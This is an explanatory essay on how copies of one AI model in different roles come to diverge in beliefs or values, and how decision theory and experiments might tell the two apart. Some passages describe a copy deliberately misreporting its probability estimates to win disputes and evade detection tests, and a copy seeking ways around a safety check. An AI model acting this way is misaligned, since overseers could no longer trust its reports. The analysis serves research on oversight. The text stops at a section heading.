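# Divergent Beliefs and Divergent Values Among Copies of One AI Model

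## What it means for copies of one model to disagree

A company can run many copies of one AI language model at once, and the copies can disagree. Belief divergence is disagreement that comes from different information or different readings of it. Value divergence is disagreement that remains when the copies accept the same facts. The distinction matters most for an organization staffed entirely by copies of one model, because it has no other staff to notice that something has gone wrong. The worry is organizational drift, in which the organization's conduct moves away from what the humans in charge want.

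Suppose a manufacturer uses one model at both its sales desk and its safety desk. The sales copy wants to ship a finished batch of products, and the safety copy wants to hold it. They may have read different defect reports. The sales copy has the factory's summary, which passes the batch, while the safety copy has a customer's letter about a unit from the same line that overheated. Or both may have read everything and think a defect equally likely, but the safety copy gives more weight to an injured customer, relative to a late delivery, than the sales copy does. Swapping documents could resolve the first disagreement but not the second.

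A model's weights are the numbers that training fixes and that determine how the model continues a text. A copy, or instance, is one running use of the model. It consists of the weights and the copy's context, which is all the text the copy can currently read. The context includes the copy's instructions, documents, tool output, messages from other copies, saved notes and everything the copy has written so far. A role is the job that the context gives a copy, such as sales or safety review. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) makes the same distinction between a model, meaning a set of weights, and an instance, meaning those weights plus a particular text.

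"Belief" needs more care, because philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs at all. Smolin and Wilder avoid this dispute by asking whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it does. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a given player in a game of hidden roles is the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. They gave each model 16 prompts per case, some asking for a likelihood and some for a decision. They fitted one hidden number per case, *z*, between 0 and 1, and checked whether it predicted answers they had held back. It ranked those answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weak ones.

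So a belief, here, is what a copy takes to be true or likely, and an observer infers it from the copy's reports and decisions taken together. (In the best models a plainly stated probability does over 90 percent of the predictive work by itself.) A value is how a copy ranks outcomes when the facts are held fixed. The two occupy different places in Smolin and Wilder's equation for a yes-or-no decision, which is

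logit Pr(act) = α + β · logit(*z*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

The degree of belief is *z*. The constants α and β set the cutoff, the value of *z* at which acting and not acting are equally likely. A decider who hates one kind of mistake more than the other will have a different cutoff from one who doesn't. A difference in values would therefore show up in the cutoff, but the cutoff also changes with the wording of the question, so it isn't a pure measure of values.

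### Where a difference can sit

Unmodified copies have identical weights, so any difference in beliefs or values between the sales copy and the safety copy must come from their contexts or from chance. Chance plays a role because a language model normally picks each next piece of text by a weighted random draw.

Weights carry many beliefs as well as values, and context can carry what at least looks like character as well as beliefs. Training can change the beliefs in the weights in strange ways. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, discuss a model that learned in training to use archaic names for birds and then also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The same three Anthropic researchers describe work by Chen and colleagues on "persona vectors", which are patterns in a model's internal activity that go with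 traits such as sycophancy or "evil". Training data can strengthen or weaken these patterns, and so can a system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a context) or a few examples of the trait. These mechanisms would allow a sales copy with months of notes about hitting targets in its context to come to weigh injuries differently from its twin.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, can also make copies differ. If the manufacturer fine-tunes its sales copy on old sales calls, the two desks no longer have the same weights, and a disagreement may come from the weights as well as from what each has read. The change may also spread well beyond sales. Marks and colleagues point to experiments in which models that learned to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm humans, on topics unrelated to code. When the experimenters kept the code and changed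 only the user's prompt to ask openly for insecure code, the broad effect went away. A company that fine-tunes for a role can't assume it has changed only a skill.

### Assigned objectives, self-regarding goals and chance

If the sales copy's instructions include "maximize sales", the copy may have acquired a new value, or it may have learned something about what its principal (the person or body it works for) wants. An assigned objective is a goal given by instruction, and a copy may follow it only because it wants to do what it was asked.

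Smolin and Wilder's experiment shows how far instructions alone can move a capable model's apparent priorities. Some of their prompts specified how bad each kind of mistake was. If missing a case of kidney disease is nine times as bad as a needless test, then minimizing expected harm means testing every patient whose chance of disease is above 10 percent. Other prompts set the same problem as a plain threshold, or as a bet at equivalent odds. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose cutoffs they plot, came closest to switching at the instructed point whatever the wording. Weaker models strayed from it, and often required better odds when the choice was presented as a bet. The simpler explanation for GPT-5.6 Terra's behavior is that it had one standing disposition to follow instructions and got new information each time about what that required, rather than that it took on a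 new attitude to kidney disease with every prompt.

A thought experiment can test whether the sales copy treats its objective as information or as a value. Suppose it learns that whoever wrote "maximize sales" never meant the phrase to cover doubtful batches. If the copy eases off, it was treating the objective as information. If it keeps pushing and looks for ways around the safety desk, the objective has become much closer to a value. If the objective is only information, the two copies may share all their values. They may even share all their beliefs, if both know that the company wants its sales desk to press and its safety desk to resist, just as opposing lawyers can both want a fair trial.

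Self-regarding goals are harder to classify. If both copies have the goal "my task must succeed", they conflict even though their minds may be the same, because "my task" means shipping for the sales copy and preventing accidents for the safety copy. Their shared value can be written as *v*(*w*, *i*), the worth of outcome *w* from the position of copy *i*. The function *v* is identical in both copies, but the sales copy ranks outcomes by *v*(*w*, sales) and the safety copy by *v*(*w*, safety), and those rankings can be opposed. Learning more facts will not reconcile them, since each already knows which copy it is. This counts as value divergence by the definition above, even though neither copy's character has changed. The copies would switch sides if they switched jobs, which is enough to show that having the same weights does not guarantee being on the same side.

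Copies can also disagree by chance. One copy run twice from the same context may recommend shipping once and holding once. The noise floor is how much copies with identical contexts differ through random sampling alone, and a gap between two roles is meaningful only if it exceeds that floor. The floor can be high. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason afresh several times about the same case, and the line of reasoning a copy happened to follow accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities it then gave. Chance differences soon become differences in context, because the reasoning a copy writes becomes part of its context and the copy then argues from it as it would from a document.

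### The older distinction in organization theory

James March and Herbert Simon's *Organizations* (1958) drew this distinction when it traced conflict inside firms to a few conditions, which *Content and process* (Gaba and Joseph, 2023) restates in a review of the field. The parties must need to make a joint decision, and they must differ in either their goals or their perceptions of reality. The need for a joint decision matters because, if the sales copy and the safety copy each controlled a separate batch, they could disagree indefinitely without disrupting anyone's work.

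Gaba and Joseph also describe something close to self-regarding goals. Units with distinct functions develop their own goals and compete for scarce resources, even while they have to cooperate. Human departments are staffed by different people, so the human evidence can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the person in it. Comparing copies of one model in different roles comes much closer to isolating the effect of the role.

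A year after March and Simon, James Thompson and Arthur Tuden combined the two kinds of difference in a two-by-two grid. One dimension is whether the parties agree about which actions lead to which results, and the other is whether they have the same preferences among those results. Each cell has its own way of reaching a decision, and the shipping dispute can fall into any of the four.

| | Same preferences | Different preferences |
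|---|---|---|
| **Same beliefs about causes** | *Computation.* Both copies expect the same risk and weigh harm alike. They work out the answer. | *Compromise.* Both expect the same risk, but one minds an injury more. They bargain, or someone above them decides. |
| **Different beliefs about causes** | *Judgment.* They have read different defect reports and want the same thing. They weigh the evidence together. | *Inspiration.* They differ on the risk and on how much it matters. No routine method fits. |

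Thompson kept part of this in his 1967 book *Organizations in Action*. Nickols (2019), in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*, lists the book's claims, including that the group in control of an organization grows as more decisions depend on judgment, and that the potential for conflict in that group rises when outside forces require its members to compromise on the outcomes they prefer. There is some evidence that the cells matter in practice. Nutt (2002), in *Making Strategic Choices*, studied strategic decisions in the United States and Canada and found that they were more likely to succeed when managers used the method Thompson's model prescribes. Nutt calls the four methods analysis, bargaining, judgement and inspiration. He studied human managers, so his result doesn't show that the same remedies work on copies of a model, but it does suggest that mistaking one cell for another makes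 a decision more likely to fail.

The grid is awkward to apply to copies with assigned objectives. A sales copy belongs in the left-hand column if it treats its target as information about what the company wants, and in the right-hand column if it has adopted the target as its own goal. On an ordinary day, both kinds of copy would send the safety desk the same messages.

### One agent in many places, or many characters

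How often copies could end up in the right-hand column depends on what a copy is, and people who think about this disagree.

One view is that the copies are a single agent in many places. They came out of the same training with the same goals, and each copy's context only gives it information about where it is and what it has to work with. In *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, a system called Agent-4 behaves as one being spread over many copies. On this view, the quarrel over the batch is almost certainly about information, because one copy has read something the other hasn't yet.

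The rival view is that different contexts can call up different characters. Its best-developed background is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a vast body of text, and doing that well requires simulating the people in the text, with their beliefs and aims. Later training picks out and refines one such character, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. On this account, beliefs and goals belong to the character more than to the network that simulates it. This alone doesn't imply that copies will differ, because later training aims at the same Assistant everywhere. But copies could differ if the character can slip, and there is evidence that it can. Marks and colleagues report a finding by Lu and colleagues that certain conversations, such as emotional ones, move a model's internal activity away from its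 usual Assistant region, and that the model's behavior becomes less Assistant-like as this happens.

A forum post, *AI identity is not tied to its model*, takes the idea much further, using examples from Moltbook, a website where AI agents post to one another. One agent, Pith, had moved from one company's model to another's and described the change as "waking up in a different body". Another spent nearly all its time spreading the hadith, the recorded sayings of Muhammad. The post concludes that agents identify with their contexts more than with their weights, that much of what they value also comes from context, and that the future looks more like a civilization of AIs than like one AI.

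A commenter on the post thinks this is almost completely false. The commenter argues that models want to do what the user seems to want, and that context changes which actions serve that goal but not the goal itself. On this view, an agent with a context full of hadith talks about hadith because that seems to be its task. Telling the two explanations apart requires a context that conflicts with the model's training. The commenter had tried this by giving Claude Opus a long racist conversation, written partly with a different model, and then asking it to draft the founding rules for an AI that would exterminate whole races. Claude refused, even though complying was the natural continuation. The post's author replied that Claude will still support any religion and fit into any culture, depending on context, and that this is enough to bring copies into conflict with each other.

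The commenter has the stronger argument about Moltbook, because the evidence from it fits both explanations equally well, and an agent's account of its own identity is poor evidence about its values anyway. But one refusal of genocide shows only that some values survive a hostile context. Training may allow different answers about how many late deliveries to accept to avoid a small risk of injury, which leaves context more room to affect the decision.

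There are positions in between. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure whether all of a model's goal-seeking belongs to its characters. In one experiment they cite, a user's message promises to toss a coin and give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless dice problem on heads or a plan for poisoning a city's water on tails, and the message stops just before the result. Claude continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many variants of the test, the same model before its later training mostly split evenly between the two. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text in the user's turn, which is some evidence against the view that only the character has preferences. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle much. They also sketch a "router", a simple mechanism that learns to select whichever character best serves some goal,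 such as keeping users engaged, even though none of the characters has that goal. If models work like that, the sales copy and the safety copy could be different characters with a real difference in values, and their disagreement could still serve a goal that comes from the weights they share.

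## Why decisions alone do not reveal whether beliefs or values differ

Whether to ship a batch depends on how likely a defect is and on how bad it would be. Let *G* be the gain from shipping a sound batch, *L* the loss from shipping a defective one, and *p* the probability that a copy gives to a defect. Holding the batch counts as zero. Shipping is then worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, and a copy that wants the best average result ships when this is above zero, which means when

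*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the copy's threshold, which equals 1 / (1 + *L*/*G*) and so depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If a copy's loss from a bad batch is four times its gain from a good one, it ships when *p* is below 0.2.

Suppose the sales copy ships and the safety copy holds. Two quite different sets of numbers produce that result.

| Explanation | Copy | *p* | *L*/*G* | Threshold | Decision |
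|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs differ** | Sales | 0.10 | 4 | 0.20 | Ship |
| | Safety | 0.40 | 4 | 0.20 | Hold |
| **Values differ** | Sales | 0.25 | 2 | 0.33 | Ship |
| | Safety | 0.25 | 9 | 0.10 | Hold |

The rule looks simpler in terms of odds. A copy ships when

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*L*/*G*] < 1.

The first bracket is belief and the second is value. A decision shows only whether their product is above or below 1, and even the exact product wouldn't be enough to determine the two factors. For the same reason, matching decisions don't show that beliefs and values match. The two sales copies in the table both ship, though they differ in both belief and value.

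Economists have long known that decisions alone do not reveal whether beliefs or values differ. Drèze (2018), in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences*, notes that in standard models decisions depend only on the products of probabilities and utility scales. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, notes that observed choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Researchers usually handle this by assuming what people expect, but Manski thinks it would be better to ask them.

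### Why bets do not settle it

An observer might try to infer *p* by having the safety copy bet on whether the batch is defective. Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory rests on this idea. If an agent's preferences among bets meet certain consistency conditions, the theory derives a probability for every event from those preferences. The obstacle is state-dependent utility, which means that a prize's value to the bettor depends on how the event turns out.

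*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) gives the standard example. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and she wants his professional opinion of her chances. He thinks they are even, but if she dies, he will enjoy money only half as much. A dollar paid if she lives is worth ½ × 1 to him, and a dollar paid if she dies is worth ½ × ½. He therefore bets exactly like a man who would enjoy money equally either way and puts her chances at two in three. His bets satisfy all of Savage's conditions. If her death would make him stop caring about money altogether, an observer would infer from his bets that he is certain she will live.

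The same thing can happen at the safety desk. Suppose the copy believes *p* = 0.4 but values points half as much if the batch is defective. It then weighs the two sides of a bet at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so it bets as if *p* were 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25.

A general way to build these look-alikes is to assign any positive number to each possible state of the world. The look-alike's probability for a state is the original agent's probability multiplied by that state's number, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Its utility in that state is the original agent's utility divided by the same number. The look-alike makes all the same choices as the original agent. Baccelli concludes that the only safe inference from bets is that the agent gives an event a probability above zero if it cares what it gets when the event happens.

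Savage replied by redescribing the prizes, so that "$50" becomes "$50 and the operation has failed". Baccelli objects that this fills the theory with impossible bets, such as one that pays "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails. Other theorists give up on separating the two factors, because their product is enough to predict much of what an agent does. The manufacturer does need to separate them, because a disagreement about estimates and a disagreement about how much injuries matter need different remedies.

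Baccelli favors a remedy from Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, who add a different kind of question. The agent ranks hypothetical outcomes, such as "$100 and the operation has failed" against "$50 and the operation has succeeded", or lotteries over such outcomes with stated probabilities. The agent's own estimate of the chances does not affect the answers, so they reveal utility alone. Dividing that utility out of the ordinary bets leaves the agent's probabilities. However, nobody could ever offer Mr Smith such a choice. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has this drawback, because it needs information about preferences that goes beyond choices.

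### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior, such as a copy's, is not usually the right one, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. The observer tries to split this complete pattern of behavior into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the agent's reasoning, including its biases and false beliefs.

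Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behavior. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out some absurd explanations. The agent might want nothing and act by rote. It might be perfectly rational and want, at each moment, to do exactly what it does. Or it might want to avoid those very actions and be perfectly bad at getting what it wants.

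A preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the absurd explanations here, as it normally would. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation that fits also generates the conduct, so none can be much simpler than the conduct. The absurd explanations add only a line or two to a description of the conduct, which makes them about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost no length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish an agent's goals from their opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify the agent's particular biases, but they don't prove this. The result as a whole also assumes a programming language in which these basic operations are short.

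They also give an example in which neither explanation is absurd. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and believe she will win because the cards favor her. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and believe he will because he is so confident. Her goals and her beliefs about who will win are opposite in the two explanations, but she calls in both.

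People use assumptions about what agents tend to want and how they tend to go wrong to rule out the explanation that the safety copy wants injuries but is very bad at causing them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. Choosing between the two explanations of the shipping table also requires such an assumption, since they are equally simple. Each has one number that the copies share and two that they don't. Assuming that copies with the same weights must have the same values would settle the choice, and that may often be right, but the manufacturer is trying to find out whether their values are the same.

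### Why a longer record does not settle it

The log of a single batch is weak evidence, and even a thousand batches can't show whether beliefs or values differ if both explanations predict the same decisions. For example, one safety copy might share the sales copy's estimates but have *L*/*G* = 9 where the sales copy has 2. Another might share the sales copy's ratio of 2 but read every file pessimistically, so that its odds of a defect are always 4.5 times the sales copy's. (When the sales copy puts *p* at 0.25, this copy puts it at 0.6.) Because 9 = 4.5 × 2, the product of odds and ratio is the same for both safety copies on every batch, so they always make the same decision.

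Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove that records alone cannot always identify which action a person prefers. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same records with the same probabilities, but the person prefers different actions in each. A procedure that reads only the records must behave identically in both worlds. Its chances of naming the right action in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. More records of the same sort don't change this. The proof is very short and depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two worlds match on everything that could appear in the records. A reliable statement of preference, an intervention, or a good reason to exclude one of the worlds can remove this limit.

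Knowing the agent's values doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that acts rationally on a utility the observer can see and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where it was observed. Their example is a medical AI choosing between two treatments for a disease that is also affected by blood pressure. They construct two world models that fit every observation equally well but imply different treatment choices once a second drug holds the patient's blood pressure at a fixed level. By the same logic, two copies with the same values could agree on every batch for a year and then disagree about the first batch from a new supplier.

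### What separates the two explanations

An experimenter can test whether beliefs or values differ by asking the copies new questions or changing their situation and seeing how they respond. The two explanations in the shipping table predict different responses to these interventions.

| Intervention | If beliefs differ | If values differ |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each copy for the probability of a defect | Sales says 0.10, safety 0.40 | Both say 0.25 |
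| Fix the stakes by instruction, then raise *L*/*G* until the copy stops shipping | Sales stops at 9, safety at 1.5 | Both stop at 3 |
| Fix the probability by instruction, then raise it until the copy stops shipping | Both stop at 0.20 | Sales stops at 0.33, safety at 0.10 |
| Give both copies a file that puts *p* at 0.25 | Both hold | Sales ships, safety holds |

If the new file in the last intervention had put *p* at 0.05, both copies would have shipped whether they had originally differed in beliefs or in values, and the manufacturer might have concluded that they disagreed only because they had different information. Copies with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.33 disagree only when their shared estimate falls between those two numbers. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that the copies share values unless it continues as new evidence moves their estimate through a range of values.

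Varying the stakes works only if the copy adopts the stakes it is given. A safety copy that adds its own dislike of injuries to the stated loss will stop shipping at a lower risk of defects than that loss justifies, so it will seem to think defects are more likely than it actually does. Weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment also strayed from the thresholds they were told to use, so a shift in their thresholds could easily come from the wording.

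The most direct way to learn what a model believes is to ask it for a probability, but the number it gives might have nothing to do with how it decides. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, check this without needing to know what the model values. They ask for the probability and the decision in separate contexts, then apply two tests. The first is whether the decision helps predict the truth even when the stated probability is already known. If it does, the model used information that its stated probability didn't reflect. The second is whether decisions shift toward the actions that suit a positive case as the stated probability rises, as they should.

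They tried this on four medical diagnosis tasks with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed a strict version of the first test, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of about 5 percent for GPT-5 at high effort and about 15 percent for Llama. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, one clearly failed and the rest were borderline. These are 2025 models, and reports from stronger ones may well be better. Even so, the results suggest that a gap between 0.10 and 0.40 is much more trustworthy than one between 0.20 and 0.25.

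Any set of interventions requires some assumptions to work. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything and be able to design the agent's environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalize perfectly to new environments. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. The shipping test requires less because it compares two specific explanations rather than every possible goal.

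### Why copies are easier to study than people

The manufacturer can log everything that enters a copy's context, whereas it could never be sure what a human head of safety had read, heard or remembered from a previous job. If the log shows that the two disagreeing copies had the same documents, any difference in their beliefs would have to come from interpreting the same evidence differently.

Asking people for their beliefs can also change what they do next, and Yamin and colleagues cite experiments in which it did. Someone who has just told an interviewer that the risk is 40 percent, for example, may feel obliged to act accordingly. An experimenter can fork a copy, duplicating it at a chosen moment so that each duplicate continues separately. One fork of the safety copy can give its probability, another can make the decision, and others can face different stakes, with no memory of the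 other forks. The experimenter can then reset to the same moment and ask something else.

A copy's probability estimate depends partly on the line of reasoning it followed, so a fresh copy's estimate may differ from that of the copy that held the batch. It is better to fork that copy just before it decides and get the estimate from the fork.

Reruns help separate steady disagreement from chance. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study data in which anonymous respondents must choose one of two options. An even split could mean that half always choose one option and half always choose the other, that everyone wavers, or that nobody has a preference but everyone must pick. Asking each respondent the same question twice isolates the steady disagreement. If half of a company's copies always ship and half always hold, two copies chosen at random disagree half the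 time, while a single copy never disagrees with its own rerun. If every copy wavers evenly, both rates are one half. Letting respondents abstain shows how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove this mathematically and check it only on synthetic data, but the method suits copies well because a reset copy doesn't remember its first answer. Reruns show that a disagreement is stable, but the other interventions are still needed to show whether it comes from beliefs or values.

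### Dishonest reports and motivated reading

A copy can lie about its beliefs. If the safety copy with *p* = 0.25 and *L*/*G* = 9 reports 0.6 to win the argument, it looks like a copy with ordinary values and a worrying file. If it multiplies its real odds by 4.5 every time, it also passes both of Yamin and colleagues' tests, because its reports still contain all the information in its real estimates and rise and fall with them. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent.

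Checking the copy's reports against how many batches are actually defective would help a little. If the copy's real estimates are accurate, only a quarter of the batches it rates at 0.6 will be defective, but a sincere pessimist would have the same poor record. Further interventions make the lie harder to keep up, because the copy must also pretend to have a ratio of 2 when the experimenter fixes the probability, and must do so in forks that can't communicate. A capable copy that recognized the questions as a test might still sustain the lie.

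Values can also distort beliefs without any dishonesty. A safety copy that cares strongly about injuries might find an ambiguous inspection report alarming and sincerely put *p* at 0.4, while the sales copy reads the same report and sincerely puts it at 0.1. Their stated probabilities differ, and they may agree on what to do if an experimenter tells them which probability to use. Every intervention in the table would then point to a difference in belief, even though a difference in values caused it. A related ambiguity arises when an agent's preferences shift with the same evidence that predicts the outcome, because its choices look just like those of an agent whose beliefs have shifted. Yamin and colleagues count such a shift as a change in belief by convention.

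An experimenter can partly check for this by having a fork of each copy read the report when nothing depends on the answer. If the safety copy's estimate falls from 0.4 to 0.2 when there is no batch to hold, its concern about injuries was probably affecting how it read the report. If the estimate stays at 0.4, the role may still have affected the reading, and the experimenter would have to swap the role instructions between the copies to find out.

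## What sharing information should settle between copies

If the sales copy and the safety copy disagree only because they have read different files, letting them talk should end the disagreement. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem is a formal version of this claim, and it doesn't even require the copies to show each other the files.

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people with the same prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. Each then gets private information and forms a posterior, or revised probability, for some event. Aumann proved that if these posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both posteriors, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

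The proof is short. Let *C* be the set of situations consistent with the copies' common knowledge, and let *q*₁ be the sales copy's probability of a defect. Because *q*₁ is common knowledge, the sales copy would arrive at *q*₁ in every situation in *C*, whatever its file contained. Averaging over those files therefore gives *q*₁, so Pr(defect | *C*) = *q*₁. The same argument for the safety copy gives Pr(defect | *C*) = *q*₂. With a common prior these are the same quantity, so *q*₁ = *q*₂. Aumann wrote that he published the result "with some diffidence" because it is mathematically trivial once the definitions are in place.

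### Reaching agreement by exchanging opinions

Aumann also gave an example in which two people know each other's opinions and still differ. In a factory version, a machine produces one of four equally likely fault codes, and codes A and D mean the batch is defective.

| Code | Batch | Sales copy's file shows | Safety copy's file shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defective | A or B | Not D |
| B | Sound | A or B | Not D |
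| C | Sound | C or D | Not D |
| D | Defective | C or D | D |

The code is actually A, so the sales copy puts the chance of a defect at 1/2 and the safety copy puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's opinion. But as far as the safety copy can tell, the code might be C, and in that case the sales copy wouldn't know whether the safety copy was at 1/3 or 1, so the opinions are not common knowledge.

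The copies can resolve this disagreement by telling each other their probabilities. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two agents with a common prior and finitely many possible observations will reach the same probability if they keep stating their current probabilities and revising them. In the example, the safety copy says 1/3, and the sales copy then says 1/2, as it would have before hearing the safety copy. This unchanged answer is informative. If the code had been C, the sales copy would have learned from the safety copy's 1/3 that it wasn't D and would have dropped to zero. The safety copy can now rule out C, which leaves A and B, so it moves to 1/2.

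Some exchanges look much less reasonable than this one. For any number *n*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting opinions for *n* − 1 steps and then suddenly agree. Four decades later, in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that almost any finite series of alternating opinions could begin a conversation between two perfectly rational agents with a common prior. The only exception is a series in which one agent states a probability of 0 or 1 and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one of their examples, the agents take turns saying 1/4, twice each, and then settle on 3/4.

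A transcript of two copies repeating "0.1" and "0.4" to each other therefore can't prove that they have different values, or even that either is reasoning badly. But the theorem allows for any private information, however contrived, and a manufacturer that knows roughly what is in the files can rule out most of the scenarios in which a strange transcript would be rational.

### Pooling the two defect reports

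When the copies can read each other's files, they can pool the evidence directly. Suppose both start with a 0.2 probability of a defect, which is odds of 1/4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable that evidence is if the batch is defective, divided by how probable it is if the batch is sound. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The factory summary has a ratio of 4/9 and the customer's letter has a ratio of 8/3, so

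- the sales copy has odds of 1/4 × 4/9 = 1/9, or *p* = 0.1;
- the safety copy has odds of 1/4 × 8/3 = 2/3, or *p* = 0.4;
- a copy that has read both has odds of 1/4 × 4/9 × 8/3 = 8/27, or *p* = 8/35, about 0.23.

If both copies would ship the batch only when its estimated risk is below 0.2, they agree to hold it once they pool their information. If the sales copy's threshold is instead 0.33 and the safety copy's is 0.1, they agree about the risk after pooling but still disagree about whether to ship.

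The pooled figure is close to the midpoint of 0.1 and 0.4 only by coincidence, because pooling is not averaging. If the copies had started from a prior of 0.5, the same two opinions would have pooled to about 0.07, lower than either, because both files would have been reassuring. A forum review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* makes the same point by contrasting Aumann's kind of agreement with haggling. In Aumann's kind, each side has to ask what the other must have seen to believe what it does. Two copies that split the difference reach a compromise that may not match the evidence.

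The calculation also assumes that the two items are independent once the truth about the batch is fixed. If the factory summary had already taken full account of the customer's letter, the pooled estimate would be only 0.1, and both copies would ship. The review gives an example in which opinions alone can't reveal such an overlap. A coin lands on one side 90 percent of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone flips it twice, and two people each see one flip, possibly the same one. Both see heads, so each is 90 percent sure that the coin favors heads. If they exchange only their opinions, they become about 94 percent sure. If they also compared which flip they saw, they would correctly end up at 90 percent if it was the same flip, or 99 percent if it wasn't.

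Two parties can agree even when pooling their evidence would change both their opinions. In another of the review's examples, two people each roll a die and estimate the chance that the results match. Each says 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although comparing rolls would settle the question. Similarly, if the sales copy knew which of six supplier lots a batch came from and the safety copy knew which of the six was bad, each would put the chance that the batch was bad at 1/6 until they shared what they knew.

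Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense, and that exchanging opinions almost always gives the same answer as exchanging evidence. But this result relies on exact numbers. If the dice are very slightly uneven, as in a variant in the review, a stated probability of 17.0 percent instead of 16.8 percent reveals which number came up. A copy that rounds to "about 17 percent" removes that information, so it is much safer for the copies to exchange files.

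### Whether identical weights give a common prior

Aumann's result depends on the common prior. He cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann acknowledges that people who respect each other's opinions disagree heartily, but he doesn't think this refutes Harsanyi, because each may suspect the other of systematic bias.

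Copies of one model fit Harsanyi's description better than any two people could, because they share all of their training. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe agents with common priors as those who "would believe the same thing given the same information". Unmodified copies meet this condition almost by definition, because two copies with identical contexts have the same probability of giving each answer.

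However, identical contexts include identical role prompts, and the manufacturer needs to know what happens when copies with different roles read the same documents. It assigned the roles before anyone looked at the batch, so a role carries no information about defects. An ideal reasoner would therefore ignore its role when estimating the risk, but a real copy may not. Suppose the sales role makes a copy start from 0.1 instead of 0.2. After reading both files, its odds are 1/9 × 32/27 = 32/243, so it puts the risk at about 0.12, while the safety copy puts it at 0.23. With a shared threshold of 0.2, the sales copy ships the batch and the safety copy holds it, even though they have the same evidence and values.

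Sharing more documents might not resolve the disagreement. If both copies read each new document the same way, it multiplies their odds by the same factor, so the safety copy's odds stay 2.25 times the sales copy's. Very strong evidence would still push both estimates close to 0 or both close to 1. If the copies read documents differently, even very strong evidence can fail to bring their estimates together. Nielsen and Stewart show that Bayesian agents can keep disagreeing, or move further apart, as their shared evidence grows.

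Takahashi (2026), in *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations*, provides terms for these differences in reading. He separates a reasoner's model of the world from its inference settings, which include how it weighs different kinds of evidence, how many alternatives it keeps open, how readily it updates and how far ahead it looks. Two reasoners with the same world model and the same observations can reach different conclusions if their settings differ. This describes unmodified copies well, since a prompt about protecting customers could easily make a copy give complaint letters more weight than inspection statistics. The framework is conceptual, and Takahashi doesn't test it on models. It also mixes differences in values, such as caring more about distant consequences, with differences in belief, such as trusting letters over statistics.

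The people in Aumann's theorem calculate their posteriors exactly, but a copy samples its reasoning, so its estimate varies from run to run. Two copies with identical contexts might give estimates of 0.15 and 0.3. If each treats the other's estimate as a clue to what the other has read, both will infer evidence that doesn't exist. Averaging several reruns of each copy reduces this error, and comparing files avoids it.

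### Acting differently for the same end

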